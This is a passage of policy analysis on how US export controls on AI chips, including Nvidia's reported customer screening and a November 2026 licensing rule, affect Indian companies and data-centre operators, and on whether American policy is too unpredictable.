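This tightening affected India through Nvidia before the November rule appeared. In July 2026 the company reportedly began screening customers against a whitelist to keep its chips from reaching China. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) warned that Indian startups and smaller cloud providers could face delays and extra scrutiny. These would probably affect new companies more, since a large Indian conglomerate can more easily prove who it is and who will use its chips.

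The November rule mostly does not affect India, which is not among the five countries that now need licences. But the control on data centres applies "wherever located", so an Indian operator would need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Few Indian operators are likely to have Chinese customers on that scale, but more may have to check who ultimately owns their customers, because the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

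Pranay Kotasthane argued in the Takshashila Institution's April 2026 brief on GPU sales to China that the controls were bringing the United States diminishing returns and that India suffered from the unpredictability of American policy. The first claim is plausible, because Chinese companies have found many ways around the controls. But it is hard to separate the limits of chip controls from the effects of Washington's own decisions, so the returns from a steady policy are still unknown. In the 19 months before the November rule, the US government banned the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 and left renting legal.

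His point about unpredictability is stronger. Washington put India under a cap in January 2025 and dropped it in May, before it took effect. Eighteen months later it drew up a new list of countries that need licences, left India off it and kept the power to add others. Indian companies can buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence for now, but a company planning a large data centre has to decide years ahead. Buyers in Malaysia had only three days' notice before the new rule took effect.
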